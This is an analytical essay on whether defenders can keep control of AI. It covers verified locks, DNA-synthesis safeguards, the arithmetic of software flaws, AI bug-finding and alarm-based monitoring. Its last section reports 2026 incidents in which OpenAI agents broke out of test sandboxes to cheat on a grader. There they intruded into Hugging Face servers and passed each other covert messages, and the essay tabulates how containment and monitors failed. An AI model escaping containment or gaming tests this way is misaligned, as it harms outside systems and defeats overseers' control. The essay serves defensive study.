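Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has produced a formally verified lock design, with a proof that nobody can pick it mechanically, and made at least three consistent copies. If they have, experts get until the end of 2027 to try to pick it, perhaps in an open challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds. If nobody makes a serious attempt, each gives half his stake to charity.

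The lock must also allow at least a thousand different secure keys, and the pickers must be able to study the design beforehand. Otherwise the lock might resist them only because they didn't know how it worked. Goldhaber questioned the need for three copies, since even one prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a lock people can make only once isn't much use, and that a picker might bend a part so that even the key stopped working.

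At those stakes, and ignoring the charity outcome, the bet was worth taking for Goldhaber if he thought he had more than about a 9% chance of winning. By April 2025 he put his chance below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how far AI alone could speed up the work. In early December 2026 there was still no sign of a verified lock, so Hatfield-Dodds will almost certainly win at the end of the month.

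This is only weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible, because apparently nobody tried to make one. Omohundro, who declined to bet, had said that these projects should happen but had not predicted that they would. Still, it is a reason to doubt that people will do this kind of work in time. Writing proofs was probably not the main obstacle by 2026, when AI systems were producing millions of lines of them. A proof about a lock also needs a formal model of mechanical engineering. Goldhaber and Omohundro listed that as a separate project, since people had translated much of mathematics into formal languages but little of what mechanical engineers know.

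### From shapes to a theorem

A proof about a lock would start with the shape of every part and the ways it can move. Solid parts can't overlap, which rules out most arrangements. Engineers could then try to prove that no continuous movement leads from a locked arrangement to an open one while the parts that read the key are in the wrong positions. Like the induction for the electronic door, the proof would cover every push and twist without listing them.

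Real parts vary slightly, so the proof also needs tolerances. Suppose the design has a bar 2 mm wide that must drop into a slot 2.2 mm wide before the bolt can move. The right key lines the slot up with the bar, and any wrong key leaves it at least 0.5 mm out of line. The factory makes each width and the slot's position accurate to within 0.05 mm. The bar fits if the slot is out of line by no more than half the difference between the two widths, which is between 0.05 and 0.15 mm, depending on the lock. The slot is at most 0.05 mm out of line with the right key and at least 0.45 mm out with any wrong key, so the bar always drops for the right key and never for a wrong one.

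That argument covers every lock the factory could make within its tolerances, but it treats the metal as perfectly rigid. A burglar who could bend or wear down the parts by 0.3 mm might get the bar in. The model therefore has to include how stiff the parts are and how fast they wear, and the threat model has to limit the force a burglar can apply. For example, the threat model might let the burglar use any object that fits through the keyhole, at ordinary temperatures and up to a stated force, for up to a day.

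The argument also doesn't rule out a burglar moving the parts to the right positions with something other than the key, such as a copy of it or any tool that pushes the parts in the same way. The proof therefore has to show that somebody who doesn't know the right positions can't learn them from the lock.

A lock with five parts, each with ten positions, has 100,000 combinations, but a burglar who can tell when each part is right on its own needs at most 50 tries to find the correct one. Omohundro says that in today's locks, the parts that sense the key's pattern also check whether it is correct, and pickers exploit this. He would put the two functions in separate parts of the lock, so that no information about the correct key reaches the part an attacker can touch.

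One could turn that idea into an exact specification. If two locks differ only in which key opens them, anything a burglar does short of reproducing one of those two keys must have the same effect in both. A failed attempt then rules out only the key the burglar tried. After trying 1,000 different keys out of 100,000 equally likely ones, the burglar has a 1% chance of having opened the lock. This specification seems the best answer to the objection about unforeseen actions, because it covers picking techniques that nobody has invented yet, as long as the model includes everything a burglar could do and sense.

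It also helps with a question from a reader of the proposal, who asked whether an electronic key with an adjustable shape and pressure sensors would count as a pick. Under this specification the sensors would detect nothing useful, so the device could only try keys quickly. At one key a second, it could still try 100,000 keys in about 28 hours, and the thousand keys that the bet requires in about 17 minutes. A secure lock would need many more possible keys, or a mechanism that forced a wait between attempts.

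In a real lock, the two effects could never be exactly the same. Suppose they differ by a tenth of the random error in the burglar's measurements. One measurement would reveal almost nothing, but averaging 900 of them makes the random error 30 times smaller, and the difference is then three times as large as the error. The specification must therefore state how precisely a burglar can measure and how many times. If it underestimates either, the theorem no longer guarantees that the lock is secure.

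### What counts as picking

People disagreed about what counts as picking a lock long before anyone proposed proving anything about it. From 1790 the Bramah company displayed a padlock in its London shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to pick or open it. The American locksmith Alfred Hobbs opened it in 1851. According to Amusing Planet's *The Invincible Bramah Lock* (2025), he needed more than 51 hours over 16 days, and the company accepted that he had opened the lock but was still dissatisfied. Its offer had set no time limit, although a burglar would rarely have 16 days to open a lock.

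Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) describes a lock whose maker had foreseen the kind of attack that later succeeded and added a part to prevent it. An experienced picker still opened the lock after more than an hour. Hackaday commented that some people would call a lock unpickable if it resisted picking for that long. Nobody had proved anything about this lock, so its failure doesn't count against the proposal, but it does illustrate the weakness of blocking techniques one at a time.

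Readers discussed the same question when Goldhaber and Hatfield-Dodds were settling their terms. One suggested deciding in advance whether a custom-built device would count, and thought it would, unless it was something like a robot arm that took the master key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another replied that any specification would have unanticipated holes, and that finding a good definition was a large part of the project. That reader wanted a trusted third party to judge the definition used in the proof. The bettors appointed arbiters from the team that runs the online forum LessWrong. This is sensible for a bet, but it means people, not a proof checker, would decide whether the theorem was really about picking.

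Omohundro wants proofs that a system is secure against a specified class of attackers, which for the most critical infrastructure would include any agent that obeys the laws of physics. No ordinary lock could meet that standard, because an angle grinder can cut through it. His provable contracts use hardware that erases its cryptographic keys if anyone tampers with it. Erasing keys can protect a secret, but it can't protect the people or equipment in a locked room.

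### A risk limit for every DNA order

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a broader version of Tegmark and Omohundro's approach, and both men are among its 17 authors. The approach combines a world model and a specification with a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification. Hatfield-Dodds declined co-authorship. He strongly supports the research as one approach among several, but disagrees with many of the paper's central claims.

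One of the paper's examples is a machine that synthesises DNA or RNA. For each requested sequence, a proof would have to show that the "risk of harmful applications remains below a conservatively specified bound". Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a limit on the probability of harm, which is easier to prove than that harm is impossible.

The limit would have to be very low, though. If machines around the world filled a million orders a year, each with a one-in-a-million risk of harm, we'd expect about one harmful order a year. At one in a billion, we'd expect about one every thousand years. Confirming the lower risk from experience with 95% confidence would take about three billion harmless orders in a row, or 3,000 years at that rate, so the figure would have to come from a model of what the molecules do.

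Dickson objects that nobody can build such a model. Whether a new virus is harmful depends on what it does in a human body, and he argues that the only way to predict this precisely is to simulate the virus and the body together, over years. In 2022 a leading team at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, which is much simpler than a human cell. Simulating the roughly 36 trillion cells in a human body for a year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much work, or about 60 doublings of computing power, even if each were as simple as the minimal cell.

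The simulation would also need a starting point. In 2024 scientists at Google published a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). At that rate a complete brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes, and people's brains and bodies differ. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough, because a molecule's toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

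Dickson is right that exact prediction is far out of reach. His argument is weaker against setting an upper limit on risk, because that doesn't always require a simulation, as Omohundro's example of a weight on a spring showed. But the spring obeys a conservation law, and biologists know of no such law that caps how much harm an unfamiliar organism can do. For a truly unfamiliar sequence, the only justifiable limit may be close to 100%, in which case the machine would have to refuse the order.

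Another reader of Dickson's critique described a similar difficulty in software. A programmer can prove that a program will behave as intended whatever inputs an attacker sends it, but it is much harder to prove that the program is no threat to anything else. It might send a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown fault in somebody's database, and ruling this out would require a description of every system it could contact. The reader considered the equivalent proof about DNA much harder still. This seems correct, because a synthesiser's designers have to consider everyone its products might reach, while a lock's designers need to model little more than the lock and the burglar's tools.

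As a challenge, Hatfield-Dodds asks what the world model and specification would look like for a biology laboratory if they had to block unsafe outcomes without blocking Kevin Esvelt's research. Esvelt is a biologist at MIT who warns about the misuse of biotechnology and also works on altering wild animals for human benefit. One of his projects aims to breed mice immune to Lyme disease, so that fewer ticks pick up the infection and pass it to people.

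A rule against releasing any modified animal would be easy to state but would block the project. A rule allowing any release that does more good than harm would permit it, but nobody can check whether a release complies without predicting how the mice will affect an ecosystem. Hatfield-Dodds concludes that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around it. He thinks none of the proposed approaches guarantees it.

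### Listing what is allowed

The best reply to these objections is to list permitted actions instead of trying to define harm. Anything not on the list is forbidden, so the defender doesn't have to think of every possible action. A list of forbidden actions is safe only if it is complete, but a list of permitted actions is safe as long as everything on it is safe, and leaving something off only causes inconvenience.

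Omohundro proposes something similar for synthesisers. He agrees that AI can't yet tell whether a DNA sequence is harmful. Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms already have strict rules, and committees must approve work that might harm people. He wants at least that level of control on synthesis machines that anyone can buy. For example, a governing body could sign each sequence it considered safe, and the machine would run only if it received a valid signature for the exact sequence ordered.

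The specification is now about as simple as the one for the electronic door. There are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ possible orders of 300 letters alone, and a single proof could cover them all without modelling any biology, because the rule depends only on the signature. The proof would still assume that the hardware matches its design and that nobody can forge a signature. The objection that nobody can simulate a human body therefore doesn't apply to this version.

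The committee still has to decide whether an order could cause harm before signing. It can make mistakes, and no proof about the machine would reveal them. But the rule gives the defender time, since people can study an unfamiliar order for as long as they need before anyone makes it. Without the rule, the machine might have made it before anyone asked whether it was safe.

A list of individually harmless actions can also allow harmful combinations. Suppose a warehouse robot may lift a crate, carry it or put it down. It could use these moves to stack crates in front of the fire exit. With 20 permitted moves there are about 10¹³ possible ten-step plans, too many for people to review. Designers can instead add a rule about the state of the warehouse, such as "the space in front of the exit stays empty", and allow a move only if the rule will still hold afterwards. If the rule holds at the start,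 it will then hold after any number of moves. This works well when the designers know which states to rule out and can describe them exactly, but it doesn't help much with a condition such as "nobody is worse off", which is hard to define that precisely.

### What the restrictions cost

A strict lock causes almost no inconvenience, because everyone with a key can still get in and nobody has a legitimate reason to open the door any other way. Similar strictness in a DNA synthesiser would hinder legitimate users much more. Researchers often want a sequence precisely because nobody has made it before, so limiting the machine to a list of familiar sequences would suit routine work but obstruct new research.

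Suppose 1,000 laboratories each place 50 orders a year that aren't on the list, and each order takes an expert half a day to review. That is 25,000 working days a year, or about 114 full-time reviewers, which seems affordable for a risk this serious. If AI systems design most experiments and the number of orders rises a hundredfold, reviewing them would take more than 11,000 people. There would be a strong temptation to hand the reviews to AI, and the protection would then depend on that AI's judgement.

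Limiting a system to a list of permitted actions is a bigger drawback the more things the system is supposed to do. One reader of Goldhaber and Omohundro's proposal thought that requiring proofs for every potentially dangerous use of AI would be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even with a massive effort to improve verification. If only one company accepted such a rule, it would probably lose customers to its competitors. Permitted-action lists are most realistic for machines that have a narrow purpose and could do serious harm. A strict list would remove most of the value of a general assistant, because its users want help with tasks that nobody listed in advance.

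Refusing an order can also do harm. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine about two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. A two-week wait for a signature would have delayed the first doses for testing, when every week mattered. A faster review for emergencies could avoid most of that delay, but the governing body would have to find reviewers and agree on the rules before an outbreak began.

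## Finding and repairing software flaws

Most software in use has neither a proof nor a short list of permitted actions to protect it, so its defenders have to find and repair flaws before an attacker uses them. A common saying in computer security is that the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. Yampolskiy relies on it, and it is probably the most common reason people give for expecting attackers to win.

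### The arithmetic of one success

Suppose an organisation has a thousand openings that an attacker could try, and each has a 0.1% chance of letting the attacker in. If the chances are independent, the chance that all thousand keep the attacker out is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one breach is about 63%. To bring that below 1%, the defender would have to cut the chance at each opening a hundredfold, to 0.001%.

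The arithmetic favours the defender when an attacker has to succeed repeatedly, and getting through one opening rarely achieves much. Suppose an intruder has to pass ten stages to reach their goal, with an independent 20% chance of being noticed at each. The probability of passing all ten unseen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the stages together catch about 89% of intruders even though each one alone would miss 80%.

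The saying therefore holds for protections that stand side by side, where any one failure lets the attacker in, but not for protections that stand one behind another. Most organisations have both kinds. An attacker who faces the thousand openings and then the ten stages gets through undetected about 7% of the time.

That figure is for a single attempt at the ten stages. If an alarm only ends the attempt and the attacker can start again, the attacker has a better than even chance of going unnoticed at least once in seven attempts, and about a 90% chance in twenty. Detection helps much more if it leads defenders to prevent the next attempt, such as by repairing the opening or taking away the attacker's access.

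Both calculations also assume that the protections fail independently. Suppose instead that all thousand openings run the same program, so that they have the same flaws. The chance of any breach falls from 63% to 0.1%, but a breach now opens all thousand at once. The average number of breached openings is one in both cases. An organisation that can recover from a single breach should prefer the independent openings, while one that a single breach would destroy is actually better off with the identical ones. (In practice attackers put more effort into a program that a thousand openings share, which takes away some of that advantage.)

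For the ten stages, correlated failure is bad for the defender. If the detectors are ten copies of one detector, an intruder who gets past the first gets past them all, and stays unseen 80% of the time. In a milder, more realistic case, there is a 10% chance that all ten detectors share a blind spot, and otherwise they work independently. The intruder then stays unseen about 20% of the time. Adding ten more detectors would cut an independent system's failure rate from 11% to about 1%, but would cut this system's only from 20% to 11%, and no number of extra detectors with the same blind spot would bring it below 10%. An intelligent attacker would also look for the blind spot.

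### When both sides search harder

AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to search for flaws. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked who gains when both sides invest more. In their model, a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* flaws at random, and the defender finds and repairs *D* at random. The defender misses a fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N* of the flaws, so on average the attacker can still exploit *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* of those it found.

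Suppose a system has 100 flaws, an attacker and a defender each search for them at random, and the defender fixes the ones it finds. If each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 usable flaws on average. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25, but this falls to 9 when each finds 90 and to zero when each finds all 100. More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first, because two small random searches rarely find the same flaws, and later helps the defender, who has missed few flaws by then. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps along its border and a large enough one fills them.

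Their measure is the number of usable flaws, but an attacker may need only one. If each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has a 99% chance of having found the one the defender missed. So with equal effort, the defender is safe only after repairing every flaw.

The defender does much better against an attacker who searches less. An attacker who finds only 10 flaws is almost certain to have a usable one if the defender has repaired 50. After 90 repairs the chance is 67%, and after 99 it is 10%. The first 50 repairs barely reduce the attacker's chance of success, and most of the reduction comes from the last ten.

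The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that attackers and defenders may find more of the same flaws when they use AI tools than when humans do the searching, which would favour the defender. In the extreme case, if both sides used the same tool and it found the same 50 flaws for each, the attacker would have none left to use once the defender had repaired them.

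### Socher's finite list

Socher's argument that cheap intelligence will let defenders close every attack route fits this model well. If a defender has a budget *B* and each route costs *c* to close, the defender can close *B*/*c* routes. As *c* falls towards zero, the defender can eventually close them all, provided their number is finite. Socher accepts that an attack may cost less than a defence, but thinks this stops mattering once both are nearly free. He also expects defenders to usually have the larger budget.

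The table applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula to a system with 10,000 flaws. The defender has $1,000,000, the attacker has $100,000, and both pay the same price for each flaw.

| Cost per flaw | Flaws the defender repairs | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 90 |
| $200 | 5,000 | 500 | 250 |
| $125 | 8,000 | 800 | 160 |
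| $100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Socher is right about the last row of the table. Before that point, however, the fall in price from 10,000 to 200 dollars gives the attacker 25 times as many usable flaws, even though the defender has ten times as much money. His argument is about the final outcome, but people also have to get through the period before it.

The argument also depends on the list of flaws being finite. A fixed program has a finite number of lines, so it presumably has a finite number of flaws. But some flaws arise only when programs work together, and a computer with 1,000 programs has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. That is still finite, but a defender might need extremely cheap intelligence to check them all. Socher's only figure for the length of such a list, about 40,000 viable viruses, is an AI agent's estimate and has no bearing on software. If a proof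 rules out a whole class of flaws, defenders don't need to list the flaws in that class.

For defenders to eliminate every flaw, programmers must also stop adding new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe state this assumption explicitly, and Socher's calculation depends on it too. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a month, and defenders find and repair a tenth of the flaws present each month. The total settles at 1,000, since a tenth of 1,000 is 100. If defenders repair a fifth each month instead, the total still settles at 500.

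Defenders have one advantage with new code, because they can search it for flaws before they release it. If new code brings 100 flaws a month and the search catches 99, only one a month gets out. This seems the best reason to think Socher may be right about future software. The argument is weaker against an AI that helped to write the code, because that AI has also seen the code and may have put the flaw there.

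### Twenty-one reports a day, three repairs

Finding flaws has become far easier since Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that Claude found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it repaired in all of 2025.

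The effect on software as a whole is large. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that publicly disclosed flaws for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. They add that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found.

The best public record of what happens after a flaw is found comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In April the company gave selected partners access to Mythos to search their own software for flaws, and it also uses its models to search open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed the company's counts for May, which Anthropic (2026) has since updated. The counts cover only the company's search of open-source software.

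| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share repaired doubled, the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, the projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers, received about 21 reports a day and released about three repairs. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take them nearly four years even if no new reports arrived. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because many reports were recent and some will be wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without having an outside security firm check them first, as it had for the others.

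The queue of candidate flaws is much longer than the list of reports, at 37,966. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic says this human review limits the speed of the whole process.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 repairs, only 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every repair that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of how many flaws have been fixed. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and that the 94.2% covers only the sixth of the candidates that were reviewed, so the figure for the others is unknown.

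VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Cornelißen cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high-severity, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. A volunteer can spend hours on a wrong report that the AI produced with very little effort. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), which describes the company's service for sending unreviewed reports to projects that want them, acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed.

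In VulnCheck's count, the findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, which may be good news for defenders. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding and repairing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If so, separate searches find some of the same flaws, as Garfinkel and Dafoe thought AI searches might. But the same model may have found some of these flaws twice, and Anthropic updates its ledger in irregular batches, so the jump is hard to interpret.

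A repair also does nothing until people install it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that organisations took a median of 87 days to repair flaws that attackers were known to be using, and 107 days to repair others. The data are from February 2026, before Mythos, and cover the previous two years. Suppose a thousand organisations have the same flaw, and every 87 days half of the organisations that are still vulnerable repair it. About 55 would still be vulnerable after a year, and an attacker willing to enter any of them needs only one.

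Some weaknesses last for decades after they are discovered. Researchers found weaknesses in MD5, a method of making short fingerprints of files, in 1996. Practical attacks followed in 2004, and many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

Meanwhile, attackers are getting faster. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, warns that a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for an AI agent to find it. Open-source projects usually keep a flaw quiet until a repair is ready, so they now have less time to prepare one. Hendrix and Faler think hurried repairs may have been breaking things when outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration in mid-November.

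Defenders can get a head start by having the best models first, which was the aim of Glasswing. Poireault cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the leading ones in cyber capability, down from six to ten months. A four-month lead is about 120 days, and the median repair time is 107 days, so a little over half of the repairs would be in place before everyone had the same tools.

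That calculation applies to human attackers. If the attacker is the most capable AI in existence, the defenders' tools are less capable than the attacker. Socher concedes that his argument fails if attackers can cut their costs massively and defenders can't. This is close to the case that worries Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky.

So far, attackers have used few of the flaws that AI found. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) put the share at about 1% in July, and in VulnCheck's November count, attackers had used 2 of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. This is evidence against the more alarming forecasts for 2026, but it is weaker evidence about an AI trying to escape control. Criminals can usually choose among many victims and take the easiest way in, so they have little need for most new flaws. An AI trying to escape one particular computer would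 need whichever flaw that computer has.

### Locks and alarms

If defenders can't repair every flaw in time, they can still try to detect when someone exploits one. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that detection matters more than prevention. His former colleague Butler Lampson used to say that alarms, not locks, prevent burglaries.

Barak mainly has in mind people who misuse AI. If an AI system's only protection is refusing dangerous requests, someone who keeps rephrasing a request needs to get past it only once. If the company also monitors for suspicious requests, that person must avoid detection every time. This is the same reversal as in the ten stages, and it applies equally to an AI that must take many steps to escape.

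Detecting misuse can also work on weaker evidence than blocking it. Barak gives the example of a biology question that 90% of people ask for good reasons and 10% for bad ones. Refusing to answer would fail the 90%, but flagging the question for closer review would not harm them. Detection also lets defenders learn about new kinds of attack before those attacks do large-scale damage. It requires investigators' time and some loss of privacy, which Barak takes seriously.

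Investigating false alarms can take many people. Suppose an AI service handles a million requests a day and its monitor raises false alarms on 0.1% of them. Investigating those thousand alarms for ten minutes each would take 21 people working full time. A more sensitive monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would require about 210. AI can do much of this work, and Barak thinks safety may require using more computing power for monitoring than for the AI's own work. But monitors built from similar models may miss the same problems.

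An alarm is also useful only if somebody can respond in time. Burglars need minutes to empty a house, and they fear arrest. If an AI could complete all ten stages in ten seconds, a guard who read the alarm five minutes later would be too late. To respond in time, the defender can have a machine cut off access as soon as the alarm goes off, but every false alarm then interrupts legitimate work. The alarm therefore has to be made less sensitive, and it loses part of its advantage over a lock.

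Barak's case is strong where attacks are slow, monitors are varied and defenders can recover from the first few mistakes. He expects such recovery to be possible with superintelligence too, since he argues in the same essay that humanity can survive an unaligned one.

### Failures that nobody can repair

Yudkowsky (2026) argues that this is the wrong thing to count on in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). One of his examples is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along its borders before the Second World War. The line had gaps, including the Ardennes forest. French generals expected the forest to delay an invading army by at least three days and probably a week, long enough to move troops there. In 1940 the German army came through faster than they expected, and France fell.

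Garfinkel and Dafoe also use the Maginot Line as an example of a defence with too little money to cover every gap. They think it plausible that France would have done better if both sides had spent twice as much. Yudkowsky emphasises that France learned exactly where its defences were weak only after they had failed, when it had no second chance to use the lesson. He counts France's many separate preparations as a single attempt, because the country could not start again once they had failed together.

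He also argues that the ability to make repairs doesn't remove this problem, because the means of repair can fail. NASA's Viking 1 lander had been on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. The engineers had built the lander to accept new software by radio in case something went wrong. In November 1982 they sent an update to help the battery. It accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, and NASA never regained contact.

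Engineers can guard against that failure. Many phones keep the previous version of their software and return to it if an update doesn't start properly. The Viking lander might have recovered if it had kept a copy of its antenna software that no update could overwrite. But Viking's engineers faced only accidents, whereas a hostile AI would have good reason to disable the backup first.

The hardest part of Yudkowsky's argument is that people can safely test control methods only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone, and must then rely on those methods with one that could. A weak system may also behave well because it can tell that rebelling would fail. He compares testing a weak system to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

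Some readers replied that Yudkowsky's opponents already accept that there will be a first critical attempt. The opponents disagree with him about how much experience with weaker systems will carry over to it, and one reader pointed out that nothing in the post settles that question. This criticism seems fair, because Yudkowsky shows that people can't learn from a failure that kills them, but not how likely such a failure is after years of practice on weaker systems.

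The long-run risk of an irreversible failure depends heavily on how fast defenders learn from near misses and smaller failures. If the annual risk starts at 1% and stays there, the chance of at least one such failure within 50 years is about 39%. If defenders learn enough to halve the annual risk every year, the total chance never exceeds 2%. With ordinary software, defenders can estimate how fast they are learning by counting failures, but for irreversible failures they would have to infer it from near misses, and an AI waiting for a better opportunity might not produce any.

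## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI companies had several near misses. The best documented involved OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that use tools and work through long tasks by themselves. During tests of their hacking ability, some of these agents reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later disclosed other cases, and *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) cites similar ones at Anthropic and Google.

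These incidents are the closest we have to a direct test of whether human defenders will keep control. But they count against Tegmark and Omohundro very differently if the agents got past a barrier that mathematics or physics was supposed to guarantee than if nobody had put such a barrier in their way.

### Nearly eight weeks

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access in these incidents to 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around then. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

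The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not work out that the intruder was probably its own agents until 20 July, after another alert. It said so publicly a day later.

Hundreds of agents took part in the break-in. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. The agents were looking for answers to the test. Many already had the answer they needed, but believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of that program didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

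These agents were therefore escaping human control only as a way to cheat on a test. They made little effort to hide from people, and even crashed a service that OpenAI's staff relied on. OpenAI still took nearly eight weeks to get from the first sighting to a full response. An AI trying to stay hidden could presumably have had more time.

The next escape came on 20 September, when an agent in training that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot on the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Days later OpenAI said it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the agents don't appear to have disclosed any nonpublic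 information.

### What failed

| Protection | What happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet, May to July | Agents found unknown flaws in supporting software | Ordinary software that OpenAI had tested |
| Repair of a publicly known flaw | OpenAI had not installed it weeks after the flaw became public | Absent |
| Safeguards used in OpenAI's public products | OpenAI left them off to measure the models' full ability | Switched off |
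| Monitors that read the models' reasoning | OpenAI ran them on other work, but not on these tests | Absent |
| Response to early warnings | Staff saw signs in May and June, and the tests went on | Human judgement |
| Network restrictions, September | They had a gap | Misconfigured |

Nobody has reported that the agents broke a cipher, got a false proof past a proof checker or did anything that physics forbids. OpenAI had "tested and validated" the isolated environment, but in its accounts it did not mention a proof that the environment was secure.

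The unknown flaws in the first row are the hardest to blame on carelessness, because nobody can patch a flaw that nobody has found. But those flaws would have mattered much less if the environment had been physically separate from the public internet. Andrew Chipman of the security firm ProCircular said it should have been, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test*. OpenAI relied on software controls instead, because some work needed limited access to outside material. It says it was balancing security against usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time.

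Leaving the safeguards off also had a purpose, since a company learns less about how dangerous a model could be if it tests the model with them on. The most dangerous tests will therefore often have the fewest safeguards inside the model, and they need the strongest containment outside it. OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

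OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from the investigation. An alert is also no use if people don't act on it, and in June they had one and let the test continue.

The defenders' threat model was wrong too. OpenAI meant most agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages, which can make a series of barriers much less effective. Suppose a break-in needs four discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them. An agent working alone has a one in 100 million chance of making all four. With 300 agents working separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is still only about three in a million. If they share what they find, the chance rises to 82%, because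 only one agent has to make each discovery.

The September escape in some ways counts more heavily against defenders than the July one, because OpenAI had already been warned and had spent weeks strengthening its defences. It had also written a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the work was safe enough to go ahead. The safety case depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet, which was false, and on monitoring detecting any attempt that succeeded. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that a kill switch failed.

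A formal proof that started from the same assumption would have been just as useless. But whether a network has a route to the internet is a fairly exact question, and in 2019 engineers at Amazon published a method for proving such properties of cloud networks. "This network has no route to the internet" is a much easier specification to write than "never harm humans", and it is reasonable to expect a company to try to prove it.

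### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first stopped the September training run, then extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It announced the wider pause about five days after the escape, and this was its second halt in three months. A pause is the simplest protection, since a model that isn't running can't do anything. But it relies entirely on people noticing that something is wrong and being willing to stop despite the drawbacks. The company also has to end the pause eventually if it is to keep developing AI, and OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again.

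Frontier training now runs without live internet access, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes. How well this contains an agent depends on how the connection is cut. If a building has no cable or radio link to the outside, an agent inside can't send a message over one, however clever it is, but if software blocks an existing link, a flaw in that software could let the agent through.

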